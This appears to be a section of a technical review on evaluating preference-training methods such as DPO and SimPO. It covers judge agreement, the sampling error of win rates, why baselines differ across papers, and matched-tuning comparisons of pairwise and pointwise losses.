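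Scoring the same answers with a second judge from another company is an inexpensive check. Mahadik and colleagues did this with a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The two judges' rankings of DPO settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for policies with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy. The agreement is reassuring for the larger models, though both judges may favour long or well-formatted answers. If a correction targets a visible attribute, developers can remove it from the answers before judging, as Ferrara and colleagues did with signatures, but they can't do this for length. A sample of human comparisons is the best check for biases that language models share.

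### Sampling error

Suppose a model wins 35 per cent of comparisons on 805 prompts. If each comparison is simply a win or a loss, the standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65/805) = 0.0168,

and the 95 per cent interval is about 3.3 points either way. For the difference between two models with similar scores it is about 4.7 points if we treat the scores as independent. To measure one score to within 1 point, a benchmark would need about 8,700 prompts.

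Comparing two models prompt by prompt gives a narrower interval. For example, suppose the first model does better on 17 per cent of the prompts, the second does better on 13 per cent, and the verdicts match on the rest. The first model leads by 4 points, with an interval of ±3.8. Papers rarely report this calculation, but anyone with the individual verdicts can do it.

Many published leads fall within the margin of error calculated by the simpler method. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on chat data, HyPO scored 34.7 per cent and its closest rival, TR-DPO, scored 31.8. The difference is 2.9 points, with an interval of ±4.6 points. HyPO led every rival on all four starting models, which is better evidence than any single lead, but the four results aren't independent because they share test prompts and much of the training data.

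Published error bars are often smaller than the formula gives. AlpacaEval 2 records how strongly the judge prefers an answer, so a close decision counts as roughly half a win, which reduces the variation. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed TR-DPO, reports plausible errors at 8 billion parameters of about 1.2 points for raw win rates and 0.8 after length control. But for Mistral-7B, some length-controlled errors are as small as 0.06 points, while the raw errors are about 1.3. Length control is a regression adjustment, which is unlikely to remove that much sampling noise.

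Arena-Hard intervals need similar caution. With 500 prompts and a 30 per cent win rate, the simple formula gives a 90 per cent interval of ±3.4 points, about twice as wide as the one Yang and colleagues report for DPO. Graded verdicts explain some of the difference. But two verdicts on the same pair of answers contain less information than verdicts on two different prompts, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

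### Why baselines don't transfer between papers

Yuan et al. and Yang et al. both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and SimPO on versions of UltraFeedback, but they got very different results for the same methods.

| Method and measure | Yuan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 40.9% | 25.1% |
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| DPO, Arena-Hard | 31.5% | 28.9% |
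| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| SimPO, Arena-Hard | 32.1% | 30.0% |

Gaps of 16 and 20 points are far too large to be sampling error. CPO's best length-controlled score in the main comparison, 26.6 per cent, would have come last in the HyPO paper by a wide margin, behind ordinary DPO. Combining the two tables would therefore give a false ranking.

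The set-ups differ, or may differ, in several ways. Yang and colleagues used preference labels from the ArmoRM reward model. Yuan and colleagues used some models trained by the SimPO team and a dataset that the team released in more than one version. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9 and searched a small grid of settings. The experimental section of the CPO paper gives neither the sampling temperature nor the settings for the baselines.

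The data alone probably can't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues' AlphaDPO paper reports 55.6 per cent for SimPO on the same starting model, also with ArmoRM labels. Yang and colleagues measured the starting model at 13.5 per cent before any preference training, whereas the public AlpacaEval leaderboard lists it at about 23 per cent, so a good part of the gap seems to have existed before DPO or SimPO was applied. Arena-Hard scores differ by only 2 to 3 points, which also suggests that the two groups ran AlpacaEval 2 differently, for example with different prompt formats or sampling settings, rather than that the training was much worse.

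Measuring the gain over the starting model helps, but it doesn't make results fully comparable across papers. SimPO beat DPO by 5.1 points in one paper and by 0.8 in the other, so even the gap between two baselines differed between them.

The judge can also change. Yang and colleagues note that the original GPT-4 judge is no longer available, and they used GPT-4.1 for their later experiments. CPO's length-controlled win rate at the same setting rose from 26.6 to 34.0 per cent, but the answers were also about 9 per cent shorter on average, so the new judge wasn't the only change. Anyone testing a new correction should save all the answers and score every method, including the starting model, with the same judge at the same time.

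### Comparisons with matched tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran one of the most careful comparisons of direct alignment methods. They tested eight methods, starting from the same fine-tuned models and trying at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates for each method. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage and have no β. The researchers gave both a separate fine-tuning stage and added a β to their losses. In an experiment on UltraFeedback alone, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent, about the same as DPO's 23.4. Tuning β then improved both methods further. DPO would have clearly beaten the original ORPO, but for reasons that had little to do with the loss.

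The table shows the tuned results for Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard and for Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries. Pairwise methods depend on the difference between the two answers' scores, while pointwise methods push each score towards its own target.

| Method | Type | Reference model in the loss | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.0% | 91.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 19.1% | 91.4% |
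| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 21.5% | 91.6% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 20.9% | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 17.3% | 92.6% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 15.1% | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 15.2% | 91.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 13.5% | 87.2% |

On the summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, and the same happened on AlpacaEval 2 and with Mistral-7B. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" were assigned at random, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places once in 70 times. Cal-DPO doesn't fit neatly into either group, since its loss includes a pairwise term as well as pointwise ones.

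The third column is the most relevant to correcting the reference term. Including a reference model in the loss made no consistent difference once the methods were tuned. The paper concludes that no method did better than DPO, which is slightly too strong, because SimPO scored 2.5 points higher on Arena-Hard and other methods led on some measures. SimPO was also at a disadvantage at 8 billion parameters because it was run with only one learning rate. But its interval overlaps DPO's, and the differences among pairwise methods are much smaller than those reported in many papers that introduce a new loss.

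DPO worked best with a β of 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B, both trained on UltraFeedback. These values are well below the usual 0.1 and below both values that Yuan and colleagues tried. The researchers also plotted win rate against KL divergence. Pairwise methods reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the plot supports the ranking only weakly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste model capacity. A pointwise loss can raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt together without changing their ranking, whereas a pairwise loss is unaffected by such shifts. This would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model has some capacity to spare but not enough for everything. On mathematics tests whose answers can be checked without a judge, the two types did about equally well at 7 billion parameters,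 and pairwise methods did better at 14 billion.

The comparison doesn't include clipping, attribute tilts, AuxDPO or an updated reference, so it doesn't test whether those corrections work. Most of the experiments behind those corrections don't meet its standard, though. In their 2026 study, Mahadik and colleagues tuned just as thoroughly but covered only DPO, with one training seed per setting.

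### Models covered by the evidence

The matched comparisons cover models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, which date from 2023 and 2024. HyPO's tests use models with at most 12 billion parameters, and CPO's use only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuning study uses models with at most 14 billion parameters, and its newest family is Qwen3, from 2025. All of these experiments train on a fixed set of preference pairs, and most test chat, summaries or mathematics.

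Extrapolating from small models to larger ones is risky even for ordinary DPO. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, settings ranked similarly on chat benchmarks for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and broadly similarly among the three larger models. But every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that did better on the small models tended to do worse on the large ones.
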